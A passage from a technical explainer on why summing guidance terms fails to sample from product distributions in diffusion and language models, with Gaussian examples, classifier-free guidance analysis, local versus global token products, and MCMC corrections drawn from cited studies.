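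Each integral runs over all the clean images that could have turned into x_t. The first expression multiplies the distributions inside a single integral, and the second integrates each distribution separately. The integral of a product generally differs from the product of the integrals. The two expressions agree when there is no noise, because then only one clean image is possible.

Du and colleagues wrote these formulas for the simple product, which omits the reference model's terms. Sampling from the simple product also starts with the wrong variance. At the highest noise level every component is close to a standard Gaussian, and the product of two standard Gaussians has half the variance of either one, but the usual sampler starts from the full variance. The anchored product avoids this mismatch because dividing by the reference model removes the extra Gaussian factor.

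### Averages over possible finished images

Rewards give a more general view of the error. Let z be a noisy sample, set β to one, and let E[· | z] be the average over finished samples x from the reference model that could have led to z, weighted by how likely each is. Adding noise to a tilted distribution then gives

p_i(z) ∝ p_ref(z) · E[exp(r_i(x)) | z]

The guidance term for objective i is therefore the gradient of log E[exp(r_i) | z]. For two objectives, the right guidance is

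∇ log E[exp(r_1 + r_2) | z]

and the sum of the guidance terms is

∇ log ( E[exp(r_1) | z] · E[exp(r_2) | z] )

The difference between them is the gradient of log R(z), where

R(z) = E[exp(r_1 + r_2) | z] / ( E[exp(r_1) | z] · E[exp(r_2) | z] )

If R(z) has the same value for every z at a given noise level, its gradient is zero and the sum is exact at that level. R(z) is above one where exp(r_1) and exp(r_2) tend to be high for the same finished samples, and below one where one tends to be high when the other is low.

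Suppose two noisy posters, A and B, can each become one of two equally likely finished images. For poster A, both rewards multiply the weight of the same image by 2 and the weight of the other by almost 0. For poster B, the safety reward multiplies the first image's weight by 2 and the second's by almost 0, while the helpfulness reward does the reverse. Each reward's factor averages 1 for both posters, so summed guidance favours neither. But the product of the two factors averages 2 for poster A and almost 0 for poster B. The right guidance would steer the sampler towards A, which can still become an image that both rewards favour.

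The factorized conditionals of the previous section remove the error because they make R(z) equal to one everywhere. The error also shrinks at both ends of the sampling process. When little noise remains, z nearly determines the finished image, so R(z) is close to one. At very high noise, z carries almost no information about the finished image, so R(z) hardly varies. The harmful steps are at intermediate noise levels, where the sampler determines much of the image's content.

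### Two Gaussian examples

In one dimension, we can calculate the whole sampling process. Let the reference model be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let noise add variance s, so the noisy reference is N(0, 1 + s).

Start with two linear rewards, r_1 = a·x and r_2 = b·x. Tilting N(0, 1) by exp(a·x) moves its mean to a and leaves its variance at 1, so the product distribution is N(a + b, 1). The guidance terms are a / (1 + s) and b / (1 + s). Their sum, (a + b) / (1 + s), is exactly what the noised product requires. The ratio is

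R(z) = exp( a·b·s / (1 + s) )

which depends on the noise level but not on z. With a = 1 and b = −1, one reward favours large numbers and the other favours small ones, yet summed guidance has no sampling error. It samples correctly from the product, which in this case is the reference model itself. The developer still faces the trade-off between large and small numbers.

Now let both rewards be −x²/2. Both are highest at x = 0, so there is no trade-off. (If the two rewards measured the same preference, the product would count it twice, but assume the developer wants both at full strength.) Each tilted distribution is N(0, 1/2), and the product is N(0, 1/3).

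The score of a Gaussian centred on zero is −A·z, where A is the inverse of its variance. The noised product has A = 1 / (1/3 + s). The summed scores instead give

A(s) = 2 / (1/2 + s) − 1 / (1 + s)

This correctly equals 3 at s = 0 but is too large at every noise level above zero. At s = 1, for example, it is 5/6 instead of 3/4, so the sampler pulls samples towards zero too strongly.

A stochastic sampler lowers the noise variance by a small amount ds at a time. At each step it moves the sample by the score times ds and adds fresh noise of variance ds. The variance V of its samples therefore obeys

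dV/ds = 2·A(s)·V − 1

The sampler follows this equation from high s down to zero. With the right score, the solution is V = 1/3 + s, which ends at 1/3. With the summed scores and a start from very high noise, the solution at s = 0 is

V(0) = ∫ (1 + s)² / (1 + 2s)⁴ ds = 7/24

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The samples have 12.5% less variance than the product. Some samplers add no fresh noise and instead follow a deterministic path from the initial noise to the image. For them the equation is dV/ds = A(s)·V, and the final variance is 1/4, or 25% too small.

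| Noise variance s | Noised product | Implied by summed scores (1/A) | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.33 | 10.04 | 10.03 | 10.02 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

In the last row the summed scores imply the correct variance, but neither sampler reaches it. The samples are already too close together when they reach low noise, and both samplers leave each noise level before the variance can settle at the correct value. The stochastic sampler comes closer because its fresh noise partly erases earlier errors. A later section covers Markov chain Monte Carlo corrections, which keep the samples at each noise level for longer.

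The two examples show that sampling error is distinct from disagreement between objectives. Adding the guidance terms causes no error in the example with directly opposed linear rewards, but it does in the one where the rewards agree completely. A developer therefore cannot tell from the objectives' aims alone whether adding their guidance terms will cause sampling error.

### Classifier-free guidance has the same defect

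Because the two tilted distributions in the quadratic example are identical, their anchored product is p_1² / p_ref. This is also the target usually associated with classifier-free guidance at strength 2, where p_1 is the model with a prompt and p_ref the model without one. At strength γ, classifier-free guidance uses the score

γ · ∇ log p_t(x | c) + (1 − γ) · ∇ log p_t(x)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary score of the conditional model, and sampling is correct. At other strengths, the method does not generally sample from p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ), although it is often explained that way. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) disproves that explanation, which fails because adding noise does not commute with raising a distribution to a power or with multiplying distributions.

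They solve a Gaussian case exactly for any guidance strength. The table below gives their formulas, rescaled to match the example above, where the conditional model has variance 1/2.

| Strength γ | Target: 1 / (γ + 1) | Stochastic: (1 − 2^(1 − 2γ)) / (2γ − 1) | Deterministic: 2^(−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| 7.5 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.006 |

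As the strength increases, the stochastic sampler's variance approaches half the target variance, while the deterministic sampler's variance falls exponentially, leaving its samples nearly identical. A whole-number strength γ is equivalent to summing γ objectives, each with the reward −x²/2, so the row for strength 5 also applies to five such objectives. In this example, the error grows with the number of objectives.

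The error can also change the shape and location of the distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated a model with two equally common classes, centred on −3 and 3, and guided it towards the class at −3. The classes barely overlap among finished samples, so raising the guidance strength hardly changes the target, which stays close to N(−3, 1). But they do overlap among noisy samples, where guidance pushes every sample away from the other class. Both samplers shifted the mean, and the deterministic sampler also made the distribution lopsided.

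Bradley and Nakkiran also describe what the stochastic sampler does instead. In the limit of small steps, one step at strength γ is equivalent to two smaller operations. The first is a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional model. The second is a random move along the combined score at strength 2γ − 1. Writing s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one, the equivalence follows from averaging the two scores:

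½ · s_c + ½ · [(2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_u] = γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_u

At strength 2, the random moves therefore use strength 3, whose target in the Gaussian example has variance 1/4. The final variance of 7/24 lies between that value and the conditional model's variance of 1/2.

Classifier-free guidance is still useful despite these results. Bradley and Nakkiran note that without it, text-to-image models tend to produce incoherent images that do not match the prompt. Developers usually choose the guidance strength by looking at the images, so it matters little that the strength is not the exponent of a known distribution. It matters more when someone calculates a weight in advance, for example to keep the probability of unsafe images below a limit. The calculation would be correct for the product distribution, but the sampler draws from a different one.

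### Learned guidance for yes-or-no constraints

Even a single guidance term requires the average E[exp(r_i) | z], which is hard to compute for a reward that applies only to finished samples. For a yes-or-no constraint, the factor exp(r_i) is one if the finished sample satisfies the constraint and zero otherwise. The average is then a probability:

h(z) = P(the finished sample satisfies the constraint | z)

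Adding ∇ log h to the reference model's score gives the exact score of the reference model restricted to samples that satisfy the constraint, a result from probability theory known as the Doob h-transform. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, train a small network to estimate h. They run a yes-or-no check on finished training images, add noise to the images, and train the network to predict the check's result from the noisy versions by minimising the squared error. The prediction that minimises this error is the average result given the noisy image, which is h. The diffusion model stays unchanged, and the sampler does not need to run the check.

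The gradient of log h is proportional to the average of the finished images that could have led to z and satisfy the constraint, minus the average of all finished images that could have led to z. Summed guidance adds one such difference per constraint. Correct guidance would use the average of the images that could have led to z and satisfy all the constraints together, which the separate averages do not generally determine.

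Jaiswal and Farooque combine constraints by adding the gradients of separately trained networks. The sum is exact if the properties satisfy the independence rule for yes-or-no properties from the previous section, because R(z) then equals one. Otherwise, they offer no guarantee that the sampler reaches the joint constraint. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits and on small molecules. The digits had to be even and above five, which leaves only 6 and 8. The molecules had to pass a property filter and contain a ring.

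| Test | Unguided: both satisfied | Guided: both satisfied | Guided: each constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strength 10 | 16.1% | 67.3% | 91.3% even, 74.8% above five |
| Molecules, strength 20 | 39.6% | 78.3% | 96.3% filter, 81.6% ring |

In both tests, the joint rate is close to the product of the two separate rates (68.3% for the digits and 78.6% for the molecules). Most failures therefore come from one constraint that is hard to satisfy even on its own. For the digits, doubling the weight on "even" raised the joint rate to 74.3%.

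However, these rates do not show that the sampler reached the product distribution. An exact sampler would satisfy both constraints every time at a strength of one. As with repeated yes-or-no properties, raising the strength does not change the target for finished samples. But it distorts the guidance at intermediate noise levels in the same way as classifier-free guidance does, and can reduce variety. With the molecular filter alone, raising the strength from 2 to 50 increased the share of molecules that passed from 88.7% to 99.5% but reduced the share of distinct molecules from 92.4% to 63.2%.

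The network also learns h from real data, whereas the identity above uses averages under the reference model. The two differ if the sampler does not reproduce the data well. In a test with small photographs, 31.5% of the unguided model's images met a constraint on red pixels with 1,000 sampling steps, and 46.0% met it with 100. The average error of the network's probabilities on the model's own samples rose from 0.051 to 0.155.

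The length of each guidance term matters as well as its direction. The gradient of log h is the gradient of h, divided by h, so it tends to be longer when success is unlikely. Some guidance methods discard this information by rescaling every term to a fixed length. Jaiswal and Farooque gave all samples at the same noise level the same step length while keeping the average length unchanged. Across two constraints and three classifiers, the share of images that met the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, in one case from 99.0% to 80.6%. With several objectives, rescaling each term separately would also change their relative weights from one sample to the next.

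### When the intermediate distributions do not exist

In the Gaussian examples, the summed scores belong to a valid distribution at every noise level, although usually the wrong one. Other combinations can be impossible to normalise, as in the earlier Gaussian example with variances 1 and 3. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Collapse of Generative Paths* that a combination can be valid for pure noise and for finished samples but invalid at noise levels in between. They call this marginal path collapse.

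The counterexample combines four Gaussian distributions centred on zero as q_1 · q_2 / (q_3 · q_4). The time t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished samples.

| | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of q_1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Variance of q_2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Variance of q_3 and of q_4 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Inverse variance of the combination | 2/3 | −1/30 | 1/7 |

The last row adds the inverse variances of q_1 and q_2 and subtracts those of q_3 and q_4. Halfway through, the result is negative. The combined density then grows in proportion to exp(x²/60), so no constant can normalise it. The summed score is still finite, at x/30, and the software runs without an error. But no distribution has a negative variance, so no sampler can follow the intended sequence. Lee and colleagues worked through one version of the sampler numerically and got a final variance of about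 2.4 instead of 7.

For realistic models, Lee and colleagues derive a criterion that needs only the exponents and the noise schedules, which set the amount of noise at each step. Let γ_i be the exponent of model i, with a negative value for division, and let σ_i(t) be the noise coefficient of that model. Then

C(t) = Σ γ_i / σ_i(t)²

If some models cover only part of the output, the developer calculates C separately for each coordinate, using only the models that act on it. The criterion assumes Gaussian noise and bounded data, such as pixel values. Far outside the range of the data, each noisy density falls off like a Gaussian with variance σ_i², so the combined density behaves roughly like exp(−C·x²/2). If C is positive at every step for every coordinate and the final combination is a valid distribution, all the intermediate distributions exist. If C is negative for any coordinate at some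 step, the combined distribution does not exist at that step. If C is exactly zero, the distribution may or may not exist.

Under these assumptions, models that share one noise schedule are not at risk of collapse if each covers the whole output. The exponents of an anchored product sum to one, so C(t) is 1/σ(t)², which is positive. This case includes ordinary classifier-free guidance. The guarantee does not hold for unbounded data. For example, aligned Gaussian models with variances of 0.1, 100 and 100 and a reference with variance 1 give a valid product, because its precision, 10 + 0.01 + 0.01 − 2, is positive. After noise of variance 5 is added to all four, the same sum becomes 1/5.1 + 2/105 − 2/6, or about −0.12.

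Combinations of models with different schedules are much more prone to collapse. For two aligned models with noise variance σ² and a reference with noise variance σ_ref², C is negative whenever σ_ref² is less than half of σ², so the combination collapses if the reference model loses its noise too early. Lee and colleagues checked 125 combinations of common schedules. Among those that used more than one schedule, 41% collapsed at a guidance strength of 1 and 80% at a strength of 15.

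Their repair raises one of the positive exponents during sampling and returns it to its original value at the end. The addition to the exponent is

b(t) = B_1 · t(1 − t) + B_2 · min(t, τ(1 − t))

It is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the target distribution stays the same. Lee and colleagues prove that if C is positive at the start, some choice of B_1, B_2 and τ keeps it positive until just before the end, when the sampler takes one last step. The developer can check this from the schedules without running the models. However, summed guidance does not necessarily follow a sequence of distributions just because the sequence is valid, so the full method also weights and resamples many partial samples, a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

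Lee and colleagues tested the repair on a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, using schedules chosen to cause collapse. They measured error as the average distance that samples would have to move to match the target. The error was 0.89 for summed guidance and 1.37 for weighting and resampling without the repair. With the repair, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on B_1. Without the repair, weighting and resampling did worse than summed guidance because they rely on intermediate distributions that did not exist in this case.

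Lee and colleagues also designed drug molecules by combining three existing models, each with its own noise schedule. At a guidance strength of 1.4, summed guidance succeeded 47% of the time, and weighting and resampling without the repair succeeded 40% of the time. Changing the exponents alone gave a success rate of 66%, and adding resampling raised it to 75%. Running the models on adjusted clocks so that their noise levels always match is simpler and also restores valid intermediate distributions. However, it performed worse than the repair on the same task, which they attribute to skipping parts of the process that matter for particular models.

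Changing the exponents during sampling helped even without collapse. In a test of generating images with several objects of specified colours, where the models shared a schedule, it raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points compared with constant exponents. Lee and colleagues explain that the intermediate distributions are very spread out when C is small but positive, and raising an exponent concentrates them.

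## Why combining next-token probabilities misses the product over whole answers

Language models have the same problem as diffusion models. Summed guidance chooses each token from next-token probabilities, but the product distribution depends on the probabilities of whole answers, so the two can favour different first words even if every aligned model is exact.

### Local and global products

The global product, p_global, is the product distribution defined earlier. It combines the probabilities of whole strings and normalises once, dividing by a single constant Z. The local product applies the same formula to one token at a time and normalises at every step. For the text so far, h, and a candidate token v:

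q(v | h) = (1/z(h)) · p_ref(v | h) · Π [p_i(v | h) / p_ref(v | h)]^(w_i)

When applied to text, summed guidance samples from the local product. This product is appealing because its normalizer z(h) is a sum over the vocabulary, while the whole-answer normalizer Z is a sum over every possible answer.

Multiplying the local probabilities along an answer shows how the two are related. The numerators multiply to the whole-string formula, and the denominators multiply to ρ(x), the product of all the step normalisers z(h) along the way. Therefore

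p_global(x) = q(x) · ρ(x) / Z

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) states this identity for weights that sum to one, and the algebra is the same for other weights. The local product is correct only if ρ(x) is the same for every answer.

### Two first words, four answers

In this example, the four strings Ac, Ad, Bc and Bd are equally likely under the reference model. They could be four answers to the bathtub question, with the first word as one token and the rest as another. The factors are again invented, and both objectives have a weight of one.

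| String | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Global product | Local product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | "Bleach is dangerous, so hire a cleaner" | × 9 | × 1 | 18% | 30.5% |
| Ad | "Bleach and vinegar, in equal parts" | × 1 | × 9 | 18% | 30.5% |
| Bc | "Baking soda and warm water" | × 4 | × 4 | 32% | 19.5% |
| Bd | "Baking soda and dish soap" | × 4 | × 4 | 32% | 19.5% |

For the global product, multiplying each answer's factors gives 9, 9, 16 and 16. The two answers that begin with "Bleach" account for 18 of the total of 50, or 36%.

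The local product uses only the first-word probabilities of the two aligned models. The safety model begins with "Bleach" in (9 + 1)/18 of its answers, about 56%, and so does the helpfulness model. Both have raised the word from the reference model's 50%, so the local product raises it further:

(10/18)² / (1/2) : (8/18)² / (1/2) = 100 : 64

This gives "Bleach" a probability of 61%. But the safety model gives the word a high probability because it would nearly always continue with the warning, and the helpfulness model does so because it would nearly always continue with the mixture. Each model's probability for the first word is based on that model alone generating the rest of the answer.

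The disagreement appears at the second token. After "Bleach", each of the two continuations has a combined weight of 0.9 · 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18, so the normaliser z is 0.36. After "Baking", each has 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, so z is 1. Multiplying the first-word weights by these normalisers gives 100 · 0.36 : 64 · 1, or 36 : 64, which is the global product. Once the local sampler has written "Bleach", it cannot go back, and it divides the continuation weights by 0.36 instead, which gives each of the two poor continuations a 50% chance.

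Now suppose the two objectives agree, and both give the four answers factors of 9, 1, 4 and 4. The first-word probabilities of the aligned models stay the same, so the local product still begins with "Bleach" 61% of the time. The global product now begins with "Bleach" 72% of the time, because one "Bleach" answer has a combined factor of 81. First-word probabilities alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the objectives agree on the continuation.

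### What the step normaliser leaves out

In longer answers, the missing factor depends on everything that could follow. Kurennoy and colleagues write the correct probability of a next token as its local weight multiplied by a continuation mass, the combined weight of all continuations after that token. With weights of one, the continuation mass is the ratio R(z) from the previous section, with an unfinished answer in place of a noisy image.

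The same problem had already come up in reinforcement learning. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto et al., 2018) studies agents that combine two learned skills by averaging their action values, which estimate the future reward of each possible action. Hunt and colleagues call this method optimistic because it assumes that the agent can earn the best return on both tasks at once. They correct for this by subtracting a term that measures how far the two policies will diverge in later states. The agent has to learn that term, which becomes much harder with more than two tasks.

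When the weights add up to one, every step normaliser is at most one, and its negative logarithm is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the local product to the component models. The local product therefore gives too much probability to answers along which the models' next-token probabilities differ more than usual. In the bathtub example, weights of one half reduce the error but don't remove it. The global product begins with "Bleach" 43% of the time, while the local product does so 56% of the time.

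The error also accumulates. Suppose an answer contains ten independent choices like the first one, at full strength. About 1.2% of answers sampled from the global product contain the reconcilable choice all ten times, compared with about 0.008% from the local product, a rate some 140 times lower. Kurennoy and colleagues show for a similar repeated example that the KL divergence between the two distributions grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

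The mismatch between token-level and whole-answer probabilities occurs even with a single model. Lowering a model's temperature raises each next-token probability to a power α above one and renormalises. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this does not sample from the whole-answer distribution raised to the same power. Suppose one first token leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to six answers with 10% each. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities gives 0.16 for the first token and 6 · 0.01 = 0.06 for the second, so the first has a 73% chance. Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the first has a 31% chance, and sampling favours the token that leads to many individually less likely answers.

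When a rule is absolute, the sampler can reach a partial text that has no natural continuation within the rule. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. They first blocked each token that would break the rule immediately. The model then wrote fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which were within the limit but could not be completed naturally without exceeding it. Here z(h) is the total probability of the tokens that remain allowed, so a very small value reveals the problem only after the sampler has chosen the token that caused it. Lew and colleagues use these values to give such partial texts less weight.

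### Physicists who are also authors

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the two products on real text, using a task from Lew and colleagues. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find completions that are likely under both, which should be the names of physicists who also write. The task uses a simple product of the two prompted models, with no reference model to divide by.

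In one experiment, a search guided by the local product, which combines next-token probabilities at each step, generated 200 completions. Each was then scored under both the local product and the global product, which combines the probabilities of whole answers. The local product gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", compared with the global product. Generic words such as "a" and "my" are likely first words under both prompts, so the local product gives them high probability at the first step regardless of what follows.

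As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that states the joint request, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the global product and 0.090 (not distinguishable from zero) with the local product. However, this result comes from one pair of prompts on an old model, and the local product guided the search for the completions. The explicit prompt is also a stand-in for the intersection. It works here because a single phrase can express both requirements, but a reward learned from thousands of human judgements is harder to express that way.

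### Minimum, product and average

Multiplication is one of several ways to combine whole-answer probabilities. Chan and colleagues place the common ones in a single family, the generalised means:

p_τ(x) ∝ [Σ w_i · p_i(x)^τ]^(1/τ), with weights that add up to one

The exponent τ controls how the rule treats disagreement. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, which Chan and colleagues call the product. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as τ goes to negative or positive infinity it becomes the minimum or the maximum, respectively. The two aligned models in the bathtub example disagree only about the "Bleach" answers, and combining them with each rule gives the following results.

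| Rule | τ | Share of answers that begin with "Bleach" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 43% |
| Average | 1 | 56% |
| Maximum | +∞ | 69% |

Taking the minimum scores each answer by the lower of its two probabilities, so both "Bleach" answers score low, while taking the maximum uses the higher one, so both score high. If one model gives an answer zero probability, the minimum and the geometric mean exclude it, but the average and the maximum keep it as long as the other model gives it some probability. For example, if the safety model never produces a dangerous answer and the helpfulness model produces it 30% of the time, an equal average would give it a 15% chance.

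Each rule also minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences between the combined model p and the component models p_i. The geometric mean minimises the sum of KL(p ‖ p_i), which is large when the combined model produces answers that a component would almost never give. The average minimises the sum of KL(p_i ‖ p), which is large when the combined model rarely gives answers that a component often gives.

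Averaging also can't make a correct answer more likely than the better model does, because the average's probability of being correct is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. The geometric mean and the minimum can exceed that limit if the models agree on the correct answer but make different mistakes. For example, if both models assign 40% to the correct answer, but one assigns 50% to wrong answer A and 10% to wrong answer B while the other does the reverse, the geometric mean raises the correct answer to 47% and the minimum raises it to 67%.

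### Tests with checkable answers

Chan and colleagues tested these rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined either one model under two prompts or two models under the same prompt. The five tasks were writing SQL queries, solving school mathematics problems, sorting words alphabetically, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and producing data in a prescribed JSON format. To approximate the global distribution, they used sequential Monte Carlo with 10 partial answers, called particles.

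The rules that favour agreement usually beat the better of the two components. The first version of the study, from March 2026, gives detailed results for three tasks. The table shows the percentage of probability on correct outputs when one model runs under two prompts.

| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Llama | 86.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
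| JSON, Phi | 83.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| JSON, Qwen | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Sorting, Llama | 38.6 | 42.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| Sorting, Phi | 27.7 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| Sorting, Qwen | 13.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SQL, Llama | 38.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| SQL, Phi | 34.5 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| SQL, Qwen | 53.6 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

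The minimum beat the better prompt in seven of the nine rows, but the 95% confidence intervals were separate in only three of those seven. The average never beat it, as expected from the argument above. In the later version, with all five tasks, Chan and colleagues report significant gains across tasks and model families except on MMLU. They suggest that combining helps most when both components are moderately successful on the same question, and helps little when one already succeeds or both fail. A multiple-choice answer can also be a single letter, and then the local and global products are the same because nothing follows the first token.

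These gains show that combining models can help, but not whether the global product is better than the local one. To address that, Chan and colleagues estimated how close each run came to its target distribution. For the geometric mean, runs closer to the target tended to be more accurate. The average rank correlation within a question ranged from 0.03 for Qwen on sorting to 0.31 for Llama on JSON. For the average of the models, the correlations were close to zero.

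The direct comparison is less favourable to sequential Monte Carlo. With the geometric mean, Llama scored 43.2% on sorting with the local product and 40.9% with sequential Monte Carlo. On SQL, the scores were 43.6% and 41.7% respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, so the local product was not clearly better, but sequential Monte Carlo used more compute for no visible gain. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that correcting the local product improves accuracy in practice. All five tasks also measure capability or format. None has a safety objective or involves the open-ended answers for which developers usually combine safety, helpfulness and style.

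### Longer answers and a safety objective

An earlier experiment suggests that sampling faithfully from the global distribution may not produce better text. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. Software normally renormalises the remaining probabilities at each step, which distorts the relative probabilities of whole texts. Gareev and colleagues removed this distortion by normalising over whole texts, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, the resulting texts resembled human writing less than locally sampled texts did. They were also shorter and more repetitive.

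The identity p_global = q · ρ / Z suggests why the global distribution favours shorter and more predictable texts than the local one. When every step normaliser is at most one, each further token can only lower ρ(x) or leave it unchanged. The same holds for products whose weights add up to one. If a developer doesn't want this preference, the error is in the target distribution, and a sampler that matches the target more closely will make the output worse.

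Kurennoy and colleagues measured the gap for pairs of separately trained objectives. Their first pair was accuracy and brevity on school mathematics problems, for which they combined versions of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model. Over continuations of at most four tokens, with a restricted vocabulary and equal weights, the local product's average KL divergence from the global product was only 0.0013. Over full answers it was at least 1.6, so a typical local sample was about five times as probable under the local product as under the global one. In this experiment, moving closer to the global product made the answers shorter and slightly more accurate.

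The second pair of objectives was helpfulness and harmlessness, tested on conversations from a public dataset of human preferences. With equal weights, the divergence over full answers was at least 0.28, so the sampling error also occurs with objectives that matter for alignment. Correcting it with 17 candidate answers per prompt raised the harmlessness score by 0.04 to 0.09 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.08 to 0.11, depending on the weights. The scores come from reward models, not people. At two of the three weightings, the weighted sum of the two scores also fell. The theory allows this, because the product maximises the KL-penalised reward rather than the reward alone, and does so only if each component model is optimal. The correction moved probability towards answers on which the two models disagreed less, and in this test those answers were safer but less helpful.

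## Samplers that correct the sum and what they cost

The summed scores are the wrong scores for the noised product, but they are the exact scores of another sequence of distributions:

p_sum,t(x) ∝ p_1,t(x) · p_2,t(x) / p_ref,t(x)

Each factor is one model's distribution at noise level t. Without noise, p_sum is the product distribution, and at the highest noise level it is close to the Gaussian noise from which sampling starts. If every distribution in between exists, a sampler that matched p_sum at each noise level would end at the product distribution. Ordinary samplers don't match it because they leave each noise level before their samples have converged to p_sum. Researchers have tried two remedies: making extra moves at each noise level, and running many samples at once with weights that track how far the population has drifted from p_sum.

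### Langevin moves and the Metropolis test

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed annealed MCMC for composed diffusion models. "Annealed" refers to lowering the noise gradually. The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw x from pure Gaussian noise.
2. Add the guidance terms to the reference model's score at the current noise level, and call the sum S(x, t).
3. Make a Langevin move, x' = x + (δ/2) · S(x, t) + √δ · ε, where δ is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise.
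4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times at the same noise level.
5. Lower the noise level and continue from the current x until no noise remains.

The score pulls x towards likely samples, and the fresh noise stops it from settling on the most likely one. With very small steps and enough repetitions, x becomes a sample from p_sum,t wherever it started, so errors from earlier noise levels fade. Du and colleagues point out that a simple version needs hardly any new code, because a developer can repeat the usual denoising step at one noise level.

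Steps of a practical size upset the balance between pull and noise. For a Gaussian with variance V, Langevin moves with step size δ settle at a variance of V / (1 − δ/4V). In the earlier example with two quadratic rewards, V is 1/3. A step size of 0.2 gives 0.39, which is 18% too large, and a step size of 0.02 gives 0.338, which is 1.5% too large. But the smaller step size is slower, needing about 11 moves to halve the remaining error in the variance, while the larger one more than halves it in a single move.

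The Metropolis test removes this bias. The sampler treats x' as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(x') / p(x)] · [k(x | x') / k(x' | x)])

Here p is the distribution at the current noise level, and k(x' | x) is the probability density of proposing x' from x. After a rejection, x stays unchanged for that turn. The first ratio favours moves to more probable points, and the second compensates for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. Once the samples follow p, equal numbers move in each direction between any two regions, so the samples keep following p at any step size. A developer can therefore take larger steps, although the sampler will reject most proposals if the steps are too large.

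The scores are enough to compute the second ratio. The first ratio equals exp(E(x) − E(x')), which requires the energy at both x and x'. A score gives only the slope of the energy at one point, and the slopes at two points don't determine the difference in energy between them. The output of an ordinary diffusion network may not even be the slope of any single energy function, because training doesn't force its outputs at different points to be consistent with one another.

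Du and colleagues therefore trained networks that output an energy, and differentiated it to get the score. The energies of composed models combine as scores do, into E_1 + E_2 − E_ref, so the test applies directly to the composition. Differentiating the energy requires a backward pass through the network at every step, which doubles the memory and computation.

### What the extra moves achieved in 2023

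Du and colleagues' first experiment used points in a plane. One model drew from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, and the other drew uniformly from a rectangle that covered two of the clusters. The product of the two distributions should contain only those two clusters. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product (higher is better) and the error in their variance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of MCMC that gives each sample a momentum and takes several steps before each acceptance test, so proposals travel further.

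| Sampler | Network output | Log-likelihood | Variance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed guidance | Score | −6.47 | 0.063 |
| Summed guidance, more steps | Score | −2.92 | 0.046 |
| Langevin, no test | Score | 1.79 | 0.026 |
| HMC, no test | Score | 2.40 | 0.021 |
| Langevin with Metropolis test | Energy | 2.73 | 0.013 |
| HMC with Metropolis test | Energy | 2.72 | 0.009 |

The control in the second row used as many ordinary denoising steps as the MCMC samplers used evaluations. It closed less than half of the gap between summed guidance and plain Langevin moves, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. However, this test used the simple product, so part of the ordinary sampler's error comes from starting with the wrong variance, which the anchored product avoids.

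A second experiment did use the anchored product. Each model generated scenes of simple shapes, conditioned on the position of one shape, and Du and colleagues combined up to five conditions. A classifier checked whether every shape was in the right place. All samplers used the same number of evaluations.

| Sampler and network output | 1 cube | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed guidance, score | 70.8% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 64.1% | 57.4% |
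| HMC without test, score | 79.1% | 76.0% | 73.6% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
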